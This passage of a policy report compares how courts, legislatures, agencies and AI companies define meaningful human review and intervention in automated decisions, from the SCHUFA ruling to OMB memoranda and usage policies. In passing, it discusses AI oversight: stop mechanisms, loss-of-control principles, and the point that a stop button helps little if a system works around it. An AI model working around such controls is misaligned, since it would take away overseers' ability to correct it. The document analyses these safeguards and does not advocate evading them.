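In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with another gap in the right to human review, which arises when one company calculates a score and another uses it to make a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and supplies the score to lenders. A lender refused credit to a person called OQ in the court papers after receiving a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA to explain the score and delete entries that OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA gave only a general outline of its method and argued that lenders made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act, and OQ sued.

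The difficult question, according to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023), was whether a credit score counts as a decision if another company decides on the loan. Nobody disputed that a computer had produced the score.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The British law firm TLT's *SCHUFA case* explains that the court relied on evidence that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender were treated as making a decision, SCHUFA, the credit agency, would not have to explain the logic behind its score, and the lender could not explain that logic because it did not know it.

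How closely a lender's decisions follow the score is a better test of human involvement than whether an employee was present. If the lender refuses 980 of every 1,000 applicants with a poor score, its employees have little influence on the outcome, even if they formally make the decision. But the court gave no threshold, so a lender that refuses 700 of the 1,000 could argue that its staff make real decisions, and it might be right.

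Under the ruling, SCHUFA may have to provide a person who can correct a score, but that person cannot grant the loan. The applicant would still have to return to the lender and hope that the new score changes its decision.

Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* (2024) notes that the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. This settled an argument over the article's phrase "right not to be subject" to certain decisions, which a company could have taken to mean that it may automate those decisions until somebody objects.

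### The Commission's attempt to rewrite the article

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law separate from the AI amendments already in force. The proposed text replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a rule that a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the three exceptions applied. It also allowed an organisation to rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

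EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticised the proposal for moving from a prohibition with limited exceptions towards permission with conditions. The two are logically equivalent, since anything allowed "only where" a condition holds is forbidden otherwise. The change in wording could still influence judges, who tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly.

The change to the contract exception would have more practical effect. Today, an applicant can argue that a lender with plenty of loan officers does not need to let software decide, but that argument would fail under the proposal. The change would affect who makes the first decision, but the applicant would keep the right to human intervention to have it reconsidered.

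Governments in the Council resisted the new structure. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft of their first compromise dropped the amendment to Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, then describes a compromise that keeps the "prohibition with limited exemptions" but adds the point about contracts to recital 38, in the preamble. The Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, restores the "right not to be subject" and keeps human intervention as a minimum safeguard. Its recital adds that where several automated methods are equally effective, the organisation should use the least intrusive one.

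The Commission lost the argument over structure, at least in these drafts, but largely won the one over contracts. Recitals aren't binding, but courts use them to interpret the law, and this one would answer the applicant's objection almost word for word.

None of this is law yet. Governments agreed their final negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that negotiations cannot begin until Parliament has a position too. Parliament should have one in February, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Until the two sides agree, the 2018 version of Article 22 still applies.

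### Britain defines involvement and relaxes the ban

After leaving the EU, the United Kingdom kept its own copy of the GDPR. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of that copy with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Regulators previously had to read this test into the word "solely". Putting it in statute makes it much harder to defend a token approval as meaningful involvement.

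The same Act removed most of the prohibition. A British organisation no longer needs a contract, a law or explicit consent to let software make a significant decision, unless the decision uses specially protected data, such as health records. As safeguards, it must instead tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making* quotes the government's description of this as a "more permissive framework". Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, notes that the change does not apply to decisions made before 5 February 2026.

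The change probably most affects people who have no contract with the organisation that judges them. A fraud-prevention agency that scores strangers for its clients would have struggled to fit the old exceptions. It can now score them if it has another lawful ground for using the data and offers the safeguards. The change makes less difference to loan applicants, because lenders could often rely on the contract exception. The right to human intervention has also become wider in one respect, because it no longer depends on which exception the organisation uses.

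In March 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, published draft guidance on the new articles, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*. Under the draft, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, a reviewer should have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* adds that the reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have authority to change the outcome. Checking refusals after they have taken effect would therefore not make them human decisions.

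The draft also says that designing or building a system does not in itself count as meaningful involvement, because it happens before there is a real decision to influence. For example, a bank's engineers may have thought carefully about which debts should count against applicants without considering any particular applicant's case. Israel's delegate in Geneva argued nearly the opposite about weapons, saying that people can exercise judgment through a weapon's design.

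The definition of meaningful human involvement is not yet settled. Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* expected final guidance later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice. Article 22D also lets the secretary of state make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, which could rule out rubber-stamping or approve a fairly light check. The regulator's draft impact assessment, ICO (2026), refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

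### California's strict definition

California has the most exact definition of the person's role. Its privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making technology apply to technology that replaces human decision-making, or "substantially" replaces it. A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the output without human involvement, and Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the three things such involvement requires. The reviewer must:

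- know how to interpret and use the technology's output
- review and analyse that output, along with any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

The second item goes further than Article 14 of the AI Act, because the reviewer must have examined the output. A clerk who sees the score but not the application, or who may not depart from the score, does not meet this requirement. The rule sets no minimum review time, but a business would struggle to show that anyone analysed a file in a few seconds.

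However, the definition excludes decisions with human involvement from the rules altogether, as Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* explains. An earlier draft, CPPA's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), also covered technology that "substantially" facilitates human decisions, which would have included many cases in which a person decides but relies on a score. The regulator removed this part in 2025 after broad criticism. The final rules therefore set demanding requirements for what a reviewer must do, but give no rights to someone whose reviewer met them and still followed the system's output.

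People the rules do cover can opt out of the technology for significant decisions. A business doesn't have to offer this opt-out if it provides an appeal to a human reviewer (DLA Piper, 2026). Mondaq's *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope* quotes the conditions for that appeal, which say that the reviewer must, again, understand the output and have authority to change the decision. The business chooses which to offer, and the choice matters to the applicant because an opt-out involves a person before the decision, while an appeal leaves a refusal in place until someone overturns it.

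### Colorado's change of condition

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have covered systems that were a substantial factor in important decisions. It would have let people appeal adverse decisions and required appeals to allow for human review "if technically feasible". The Act never took effect. After repeated complaints of over-regulation, the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

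Colorado's new law applies when an automated tool "materially influences" a consequential decision, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). This trigger is wider than one limited to "solely" automated decisions. It can include a refusal by a loan officer who took the decision seriously but gave real weight to a score. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

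The right itself is weaker than it was in the 2024 provision. Particle News' *Colorado narrows AI law and shifts oversight to decision-level disclosure*, a summary by a news aggregator, says people can seek "meaningful human review to the extent commercially reasonable". The word "meaningful" is new and makes the description of the review stricter, but the new condition makes it easier for a company to refuse one. Human review is nearly always technically feasible, because a company can hire someone to read the file. Whether it is commercially reasonable depends on the company's costs, which the company knows better than the applicant does.

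*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the American privacy group EPIC, adds that many of the industries likely to use these tools are exempt. The law requires the attorney general to make rules before it takes effect, and those rules could clarify what "commercially reasonable" means.

### One refused loan

Suppose someone applies online for a loan of 10,000 to buy a car. The lender's software finds a record of an old unpaid debt, gives the application a low score and refuses it within seconds. The applicant paid off the debt last year, but the record is out of date. In a second version, a loan officer spends ten minutes on the file, sees the same debt, relies heavily on the score and refuses the loan.

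| Law | Software refuses alone | Officer refuses after studying the file | Who reviews, and with what power |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Review afterwards, on request | None from the lender; perhaps one from a credit agency that supplied the score | Someone acting for the organisation, with authority to change the decision, according to regulators |
| UK Act of 2025 | Review afterwards, on request | None, if the officer's involvement was meaningful | Someone acting for the organisation; the applicant can contest the result |
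| California's rules | An opt-out beforehand or an appeal afterwards, as the business chooses | None | For an appeal, a reviewer who understands the output and may change the decision |
| Colorado's new law, from 2027 | Review afterwards, if commercially reasonable | The same, if the score materially influenced the refusal | A person who carries out a "meaningful" review and reconsiders the decision |

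In the EU, the lender would probably rely on the contract exception. The applicant can ask for human intervention, send proof of payment and contest the refusal, and the lender normally has a month to respond. The employee who handles the request must be able to reverse the refusal but need not do so. The employee can correct the record of the debt and still refuse if the applicant's income is too low. British law gives the applicant much the same review, but the lender does not need an exception to automate the decision.

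In the second version, the officer made the same mistake as the software, but Article 22 gives the applicant no right to have the lender review it, because the decision was not based "solely" on automated processing. The applicant can still have the wrong record corrected under other parts of the GDPR, though this does not oblige the lender to reconsider. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, gives consumers a right to human intervention when a credit assessment merely "involves" automated processing, including the right to request a review of a refusal. An applicant for an ordinary consumer loan may therefore have more protection under this directive than under the GDPR.

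California's careful definition of a human reviewer may not help someone who is refused a loan, because the privacy statute behind the state's rules exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers. This exemption includes most of what a bank collects for a consumer loan. Federal credit law requires the lender to give reasons for the refusal, but not to have a person reconsider it. The California rules would matter more to someone turned down by software for a job or a flat.

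In Colorado, a lender that is not exempt must explain the refusal and the tool's role within 30 days and let the applicant correct factual errors. The applicant can then request a human review, and the lender may reply that reviews cost too much. Suppose the lender refuses 2,000 applications a week and a proper review takes 15 minutes. Reviewing every refusal would take 500 hours a week, the work of 12 or 13 full-time employees. If only one applicant in ten asks, reviews would take 50 hours, little more than one employee's week. A lender of that size would struggle to call this commercially unreasonable, unless the attorney general's rules let it count the cost of reviewing everyone.

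## What do national strategies and rules for government agencies promise?

Governments also use AI to help make decisions about the people they serve, such as who gets a housing loan, a permit or a job interview. Some of their promises about human involvement appear in strategies, which state aims, and others in rules that agencies have to follow. The wording is so similar that readers can rarely tell from a quoted phrase which kind of document it comes from.

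### The OECD's change from "determination" to "oversight"

Much of this vocabulary appears in the AI principles that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted in 2019 and revised in May 2024. The principles aren't legally binding, but the G20, which includes China and the United States, based its own on the 2019 text.

The 2019 version called for safeguards suited to the context, "such as capacity for human determination". The 2024 version calls for "capacity for human agency and oversight". The newer wording is probably weaker, because "determination" suggests that a person decides, whereas people can oversee a system that makes every decision itself.

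The OECD also added that if a system risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways, mechanisms should ensure that it can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed". The OECD doesn't say in this sentence who would do this, and it qualifies the provision with "as appropriate". A benefits office could comply by having a procedure for retiring its software, without giving a refused applicant anyone to talk to.

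Chinese documents tend to use the word "control". Ethical norms that a government expert committee issued in 2021 call for AI to remain under human control at all times. Under the norms, this means that people should have full power to make their own decisions. They may decline an AI service, and may leave an interaction or suspend a system's operation at any time. The right to suspend sounds stronger than anything in the OECD text, but the norms don't specify who holds it. A bank's customer can hardly switch off the bank's credit model, so in practice the right probably belongs to the system's operator, who already had that power.

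In September 2025, the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document from a national standards committee, added a principle on preventing loss of control. The principle mainly addresses systems that nobody can restrain, rather than officials who follow a score without thinking. Neither Chinese document is a law.

The American AI Action Plan of July 2025, also a strategy, recommends giving federal employees access to advanced language models wherever these would help their work, and calls for research on controlling AI systems. It creates no duty of human review and no right to opt out. The White House's budget office sets duties of that kind for civilian agencies in the United States, and it took many of them from an earlier strategy that promised more.

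### The Blueprint's human alternative

The Biden administration published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding white paper, in October 2022. The White House's *Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback* sets out one of the Blueprint's five principles, that people should be able to opt out of an automated system in favour of a human alternative, "where appropriate". Unusually, the Blueprint partly defines this qualifier. Appropriateness depends on what people can reasonably expect in the context, with a focus on broad access and protection from especially harmful effects.

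The Blueprint also describes what would make a human review useful. It says agencies and companies should staff the review system well enough to give timely answers, and publish average and maximum waiting times. If the reviewer overrules a decision, someone should enter the new decision throughout the system and undo the consequences of the old one. Otherwise, a person who wins an appeal against a false fraud alert could still be listed as a fraudster in a second database.

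One of the White House examples shows why formal authority to override a system isn't enough. A hospital's software confused a patient's medication history with her dog's and marked her as someone who should not receive pain medication. She tracked down the explanation, but the doctors were afraid to override the system, so she went without pain relief.

The Blueprint comes closer than most of the binding rules that followed it to describing what people need to be able to intervene, because it covers time and staffing as well as authority. It also says automated systems should not intervene directly in high-risk situations, such as sentencing or medical care, without human consideration. However, almost every sentence uses "should", and no agency had to comply.

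### What two budget-office memoranda kept and dropped

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues instructions that federal agencies must follow. In March 2024, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10) turned parts of the Blueprint into requirements. The Trump administration replaced it on 3 April 2025 with OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21).

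Both memoranda require an agency to follow minimum practices for AI that significantly affects people's rights or safety, or to stop using that AI. Most agencies had to meet the 2024 practices from 1 December 2024, so these were in effect for only about four months. The 2025 memorandum gave agencies another year to document that they had put its practices in place.

In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) were struck by how much survived the change of president. Friedler had co-written the Blueprint and contributed to the 2024 memorandum. The newer memorandum has about 9,700 words, down from 14,700, and they say it is often hard to tell policy changes from editorial cuts. The duties on human involvement changed as follows.

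| Subject | Blueprint, 2022 | Memorandum of 2024 | Memorandum of 2025 | Change from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opting out in favour of a person | "Where appropriate" | Required "where practicable", with exceptions | Only from pilot projects, "when possible" | Dropped, apart from pilots |
| Contesting a decision | Timely human consideration | Timely human consideration, "where practicable" | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate" | Kept and reworded |
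| If no appeal is possible | Not addressed | Another mechanism for human oversight | No requirement | Dropped |
| Telling people that AI led to an adverse decision | Covered by a separate principle on notice | Required, consistent with other law | No requirement | Dropped |
| Decisions that AI may not make alone | High-risk ones, such as sentencing | Each agency must identify them | Oversight and intervention must be "suitable" | Looser |
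| Training against automation bias | Recommended | Required | Training must cover "associated risks" | Looser |
| Human review of the system itself | Regular assessment | At least once a year | "Periodic", and "where feasible" | Looser |

The 2024 opt-out did not apply to AI used solely to detect fraud or investigate crimes, and an agency's chief AI officer could waive it if a human alternative would be less fair or cause undue hardship. Still, it would have let many people refuse an automated decision before it was made. The 2025 version offers a choice only to people who might encounter a pilot project, and pilots are exempt from the minimum practices.

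Friedler and Selbst read the removal of notice and opt-out as a shift from individual rights towards managing risk. The loss of notice may also weaken the right of appeal, which remains but depends on notice. Suppose software at a federal agency wrongly rejects an application for a housing loan. Under the 2024 text, the agency had to tell the applicant that AI had led to the decision and how to contact someone about it. Under the 2025 text, the applicant can still get a human review "when appropriate", but may have no reason to suspect a software error. Other laws may require the agency to explain the rejection, which would help if the explanation mentioned the software.

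Some of the 2025 rewording extended safeguards to more uses of AI, but one of those safeguards also gained a new qualification. In 2024, the right to contest a decision covered AI that affected people's rights, but not AI that affected only their safety. OMB merged these categories in 2025 into "high-impact" AI, so the right now covers both. The 2024 memorandum required a fail-safe, a mechanism that limits harm if the AI goes wrong, only where immediate human intervention was impracticable. The 2025 version requires one for all high-impact uses, but adds "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". An agency that has no practice of building fail-safes could try to cite that wording as a reason not to start.

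The later memorandum did not change the duty to stop using AI that does not meet the minimum practices. Neither memorandum contains a firmer requirement to intervene, but this one applies to the system as a whole, and a clerk who sees one wrong refusal has no comparable duty to correct it.

### How human review can take a system out of the rules

The 2025 memorandum was still in force at the end of August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, explained how to apply it to recruitment. AI counts as high-impact only if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects. The 2024 memorandum used the same phrase, which is narrower than the Blueprint's test of whether a system could "meaningfully impact" people.

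OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) argues that an AI output generally isn't a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. So a tool that screens CVs can fall outside the category if an official takes these steps. The memorandum then doesn't require the agency using the tool to test it beforehand, monitor it for harm, or provide human oversight and appeal.

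The word "solely" in the EU's data protection law has a similar effect, because a person's involvement removes a protection. OPM tries to prevent abuse of its own test, which it calls "functional, not formal", by telling agencies to treat a tool as high-impact if officials approve its outputs without looking at the underlying record. An official whose written reasons only restate the AI's reasons has not reviewed the case independently.

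This demanding standard removes much of the reason for buying the tool. If 200 people apply for a post and each full application takes ten minutes to read, reading them all takes over 33 hours. Reading only the AI's summaries, at two minutes each, takes the official less than seven hours, but then the reasons for rejection probably come from the summaries. The tool can still save some time while meeting the standard, for example by pointing to the page that proves an applicant's qualification.

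OPM makes its own test a little less clear by telling agencies to establish the tool's accuracy through sampling "sufficient to support the official's reliance". An official who relies on a tool because earlier samples looked good is not judging each application independently. The memo does ask for particular attention to decisions that would remove someone from consideration.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to the reasoning. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), Anex-Ries says that this reasoning lets a tool have a large effect on an outcome without counting as high-impact, and that several agencies have already applied it to tools that do not make the decision directly. OPM's test answers the objection if officials read the files. If they don't, applicants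 lose the safeguards as well as the review, and the agency that wants to use the tool also decides whether the test is met.

### Canada ties the human role to the impact

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, avoids part of this problem because it also covers systems that only assist an official. A department first fills in a questionnaire about the planned system. According to Friedler and Selbst, the questions cover matters such as the stakes, the kind of decision and how easily someone could reverse it. The resulting score places the system in one of several tiers with increasingly strict requirements.

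There are four tiers. In the lower two, where effects are moderate at most and usually reversible, the system may decide without direct human involvement. In the upper two, a person must make the final decision. This is much clearer than "suitable" oversight, because people can tell from the tier of their case whether a person has to decide it.

The weak point is the score, which Friedler and Selbst note a department can lower by answering questions about how it will mitigate the risks. A system just above the boundary could drop to the second tier, and no longer require a human decision, because the department promised good documentation and consultation. Those measures may well reduce the risk, but they do not replace a person who can look at an unusual case. Departments must publish their assessments, so outsiders can at least see how they answered.

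The Canadian rule also sets no minimum time for the final decision, so quick, routine approval could formally satisfy it.

### New definitions for agents and routine work

These rules are mostly written for a system that produces one output about one person. AI agents carry out a series of actions, such as reading a claim, checking it against other records, writing to the claimant and making a payment. Governments have begun to write separate guidance for agents.

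Australia added material on agents to its technical standard for government AI in 2026. The standard's *Key terms* page defines a human in the loop as someone who reviews the system's inputs and outputs and makes the final decision. This is stricter than Baum and Laux's causal test, because a clerk who clicks "approve" without seeing the inputs would pass that test. The standard defines "on the loop" and "out of the loop" in the usual way.

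The page defines human oversight much more loosely, as governance mechanisms that involve people in "supervising, approving, or auditing AI actions". Because of the "or", an agency could let an agent run with the human out of the loop, have someone audit its logs every quarter, and accurately call this human oversight. *Key terms* also defines a "control tower" as central governance that monitors and manages AI systems' performance, risks and costs, but the definition does not include stopping a system.

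Singapore's digital regulator published a voluntary framework for AI agents in January 2026, aimed at organisations in general. The framework recommends checkpoints at which an agent must get a person's approval, especially before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and monitoring the agent between them. It also warns that people who approve too many requests stop paying attention.

This approach reduces the time needed for review or allows more time for each decision. If an agent handles 500 claims a day in 40 steps each, a person who spent ten seconds approving each of the 20,000 steps would need more than 55 hours. Approving only the 500 payments, at one minute each, would take a little over eight hours. If only the 50 largest payments needed approval, the person could spend ten minutes on each in the same time. But the other 450 payments would then go through unexamined, like the cases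 the hospital nurse passes over to concentrate on the doubtful ones, and a small payment may matter more to a poor claimant than a large one does to a company.

Under the State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation*, a form dated 16 June 2026, human review requires a responsible individual to confirm that an output is correct, suitable for use and something they will stand behind. The reviewer should be able to say honestly, "If this is wrong, it's on me". Departments must specify what people will review, who may review it and who gives final approval, which settles more than most of the national texts do.

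The form allows an exception that doesn't fit this definition. For repetitive processes, such as using AI to turn scanned pages into text, "sampling may constitute sufficient human review". Suppose the software reads 10,000 pages and gets 100 wrong. Someone who checks a random 200 should expect to find two of the errors, and has about a 13% chance of finding none. Nobody has confirmed the other 9,800 pages, so for those the person is at best on the loop, although the document's title refers to a human in the loop.

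The form sets no sample size and includes no instructions for handling errors found in the sample. Sampling is often sensible, since reading every scanned page would defeat the purpose of scanning, but an error in a scanned date of birth can cause someone to lose a pension. Oregon requires more detailed plans for uses flagged as higher-risk, which should cover such cases as long as someone flags them.

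The five questions for any clause give different results for these documents.

| Document | Who acts | What they may do, and when | Information and time | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles, 2024 | Not stated | Override, repair or decommission a harmful system | Not stated | No |
| Chinese ethical norms, 2021 | "Humans" | Decline, leave or suspend, at any time | Not stated | No |
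| White House, 2022 | A trained reviewer | Reconsider and remedy, before harm where possible | Training; timely, with adequate staff | No |
| OMB, 2024 | Agency staff | Take over on request, or reconsider afterwards | Training on automation bias; "timely" | Agencies, until April 2025 |
| OMB, 2025 | Agency staff | Intervene as "suitable"; review afterwards when appropriate | Training; "timely" | Agencies, but it gives the public no rights |
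| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Nobody | No stated power over a decision | Not stated | No |
| Canadian directive | An official, in the upper two tiers | Make the final decision | No minimum time | Federal departments |
| *Key terms*, 2026 | "A human" | Decide, intervene or audit, depending on the term | Inputs and outputs, if in the loop | Definitions alone impose no duty |
| Singapore's framework, 2026 | People whom the organisation chooses | Approve certain actions beforehand, and monitor the rest | Enough to judge the request; no minimum time | No |
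| State of Oregon, 2026 | A named or approved reviewer | Check and approve before release, sometimes by sample | Sources and citations, ideally; no minimum time | State staff, through the state's AI policy |

### Are agents moving the language from approval to supervision?

The newest documents give more room to supervision but still keep approval in some cases. Under Australia's strictest term, a person must still make the final decision, and Singapore keeps approval for the most important actions. Canada's rule for its upper tiers predates AI agents and applies to whatever technology a department uses. The clearest retreat from approval came in 2025, when the United States stopped requiring agencies to list what AI may not do alone. That change was part of a memorandum meant to speed up AI adoption in general, so AI agents probably weren't the main cause.

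Staff cuts may push the change further than drafters intend. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said in an October speech that the department no longer had the resources for a human in the loop after cutbacks. He said AI tools would have to "do the work, and then report back to us". At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, supported keeping humans in the loop.

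Rojas was giving one official's view, not announcing a policy, and set conditions. Agents should have minimal privileges, and should run without a person only where the agency has a good risk management framework, has analysed its networks and monitors them continuously. In Baum and Laux's terms, limits on what an agent may do are anticipatory supervision. If they are set well, these limits work even when nobody is watching. For example, an agent with no access to the payment system cannot pay the wrong person.

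These limits protect a network better than they protect loan applicants. An agent with permission to assess farm loans can wrongly refuse a farmer without exceeding its privileges. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for decisions on federal loans, so the department would have to provide "suitable" human oversight and intervention for such an agent. If a report arrives after the refusal has gone out, someone could still reverse the decision, but the memorandum does not specify how soon anyone must read the report.

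## What do AI companies' policies commit them to?

Much of the AI that agencies and armed forces use comes from a few companies, which publish their own promises about human involvement. These promises differ in who has to keep them. Usage policies mostly set rules for customers, so a company that "requires human review" is usually requiring someone else to do it. Principles describe the company's own conduct, and safety frameworks set out when it will hold back a model. Documents on model behaviour describe how the model should act.

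### Review by the customer

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) ruled out "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review" and listed 13 such areas, including housing, credit and migration. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, refers instead to high-stakes "actions", including transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to essential services. The new word suits AI agents because it also covers steps such as filing eviction papers. If a landlord decided to evict a tenant and an agent then filed the papers by itself, the landlord could argue under the old text that a person had made the decision.

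Neither version of the clause defines human review or specifies who should do it, whether it must happen before the action takes effect, or whether the reviewer needs the power to change anything. A lender whose clerk looks through the refusals a week later could claim to comply. OpenAI words the duty differently in its other documents, so they don't clarify what the clause requires. Its rules for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's tool for carrying out tasks online, call only for "human involvement". In a written reply published by Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) describes its policies as requiring "appropriate human review", but the word "appropriate" is not in the clause.

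Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has rewritten its clause several times, and the current version is much more exact. It took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms.

| Version | Who must review | What they review, and when | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | A qualified professional | Legal, medical and financial advice to consumers, before it goes out; automated decisions on credit, jobs and housing are banned | |
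| June 2024 | A qualified professional in the field | Advice to individuals and decisions about them, in a longer list of areas, before they become final | Review replaces the ban |
| September 2025 | As before | Only outputs that reach consumers | Narrower, though Anthropic called it a clarification |
| November 2026 | A qualified person with authority to change the output | Each high-risk recommendation, before anyone receives it as advice or acts on it | Tighter, with listed exclusions |

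The end of the ban may have been a smaller retreat than it looks, because Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) prohibited only "automated decisions" in those areas, and a decision that a person made with Claude's help was arguably not automated. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) then expressly required the person's review. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) narrowed the rules to exclude dealings between businesses, which may have mattered more than ending the ban, since an employer could have claimed that its internal ranking of applicants never reached a consumer. That claim would now fail, because the current rules apply to "anyone" who uses the products for high-risk recommendations, which include screening and ranking job candidates.

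Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires the reviewer to "meaningfully review" the recommendation and to have the training or experience to evaluate it. For the retail chain whose software rejects 900 of 1,200 applicants, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act arguably lets the software vendor provide for a check of only one rejection in ten. If the vendor had built the tool on Claude, a qualified person would have to review all 900 before the chain acted on them. On paper, a private contract therefore requires more of the chain than the EU's AI law does. OpenAI's clause probably also requires a review of all 900, since sampling would leave 810 rejections unreviewed, but the chain could argue that sampling is a form of human review.

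Anthropic's rules for machines come even closer to intervention capacity. When Claude controls equipment that could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it "at any time". The equipment must stop or hold a safe state when that person steps in or when the connection to Anthropic fails. Limits on things like speed, force or dose must come from the equipment or a separate controller, so a mistake by the model can't override them.

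The exclusions remove some of this protection. Certain decisions that wholly favour the person affected don't need review, so an insurer may let Claude pay a claim in full without review, but not pay half of it. This is sensible because a mistake would do the claimant little harm. The exclusion for internal summaries and analysis that are not the final recommendation is more doubtful. A recruiter who reads only Claude's summaries of the CVs may be outside the rules even if the summaries largely determine who gets an interview.

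Both companies monitor use and can cut off a customer who breaks the rules, but they have no obvious way to see whether a recruiter has read a CV before clicking "reject".

Since 2024, Anthropic's policy has let the company tailor restrictions for certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. OpenAI requires its own "review and approval" of national security uses, and extended this requirement to law enforcement in 2026. OpenAI reviews the planned use rather than particular outputs.

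Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI had a simpler rule, a ban on "military and warfare" uses, as The Intercept (2024) reported. A spokesperson quoted by Naval Technology said it had been unclear whether the ban allowed beneficial work, such as cybersecurity tools developed with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. This was a fair complaint about a broad ban. But a ban on military use doesn't need to specify what the human does. Without such a ban, much more depends on phrases like "appropriate human judgment".

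### What companies say about their own conduct

In 2018 Google promised that its AI technologies would be "subject to appropriate human direction and control". Its *AI Principles*, revised in February 2025, instead refer to "implementing appropriate human oversight". Both versions say "appropriate", but "oversight" is weaker than "direction and control" because someone who oversees a system may only be watching it. The new phrase also appears in a list of what responsible development "means", without the "will" that made the old sentence a promise.

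Google's removal of four excluded uses was a bigger change. The company had said it would not design or deploy weapons whose principal purpose was to injure people, or surveillance technology that violated internationally accepted norms. An outsider could more easily check whether Google kept to those exclusions than whether its oversight was appropriate. Fortune (2025) reported that a spokesperson, asked about the change, pointed to a blog post which argued that democracies should lead in AI development, guided by values such as freedom and respect for human rights. That is a reason to work with democratic armed forces, which the 2018 principles already allowed in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue, but it does not explain why Google replaced "control" with "oversight".

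In safety frameworks, companies make a more specific promise, to stop if their models become too dangerous for their safeguards. Anthropic's framework used to commit it to pausing whether or not competitors did, but the company dropped those commitments in February 2026. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the statement's organisers cited this decision. A serious argument for dropping such a promise is that a careful company that stops alone may leave the field to less careful ones. But outsiders can no longer hold Anthropic to a pause. The company may still choose to pause, but it would make that decision at the time, when it has the most to lose by stopping.

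Documents on model behaviour place the duty on the model. Anthropic told Axios in November 2026 that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. This matters because a stop button is little use if the system works around it. But the duty is only not to interfere, so a model can fulfil it even when nobody is in a position to stop anything. Fulfilling it also depends on the training succeeding, whereas a company can decide to hire a reviewer. OpenAI's principles for national security work accordingly treat specifications of model behaviour as one safeguard among several, including contract terms and oversight of customers.

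### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026). The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of military contracts.

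The two sides disputed whether a supplier's contract could forbid something that the law and the Pentagon's policies allow. They did not necessarily disagree about what the military should do. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reports that the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. The Pentagon also had its own directive on autonomous weapons.

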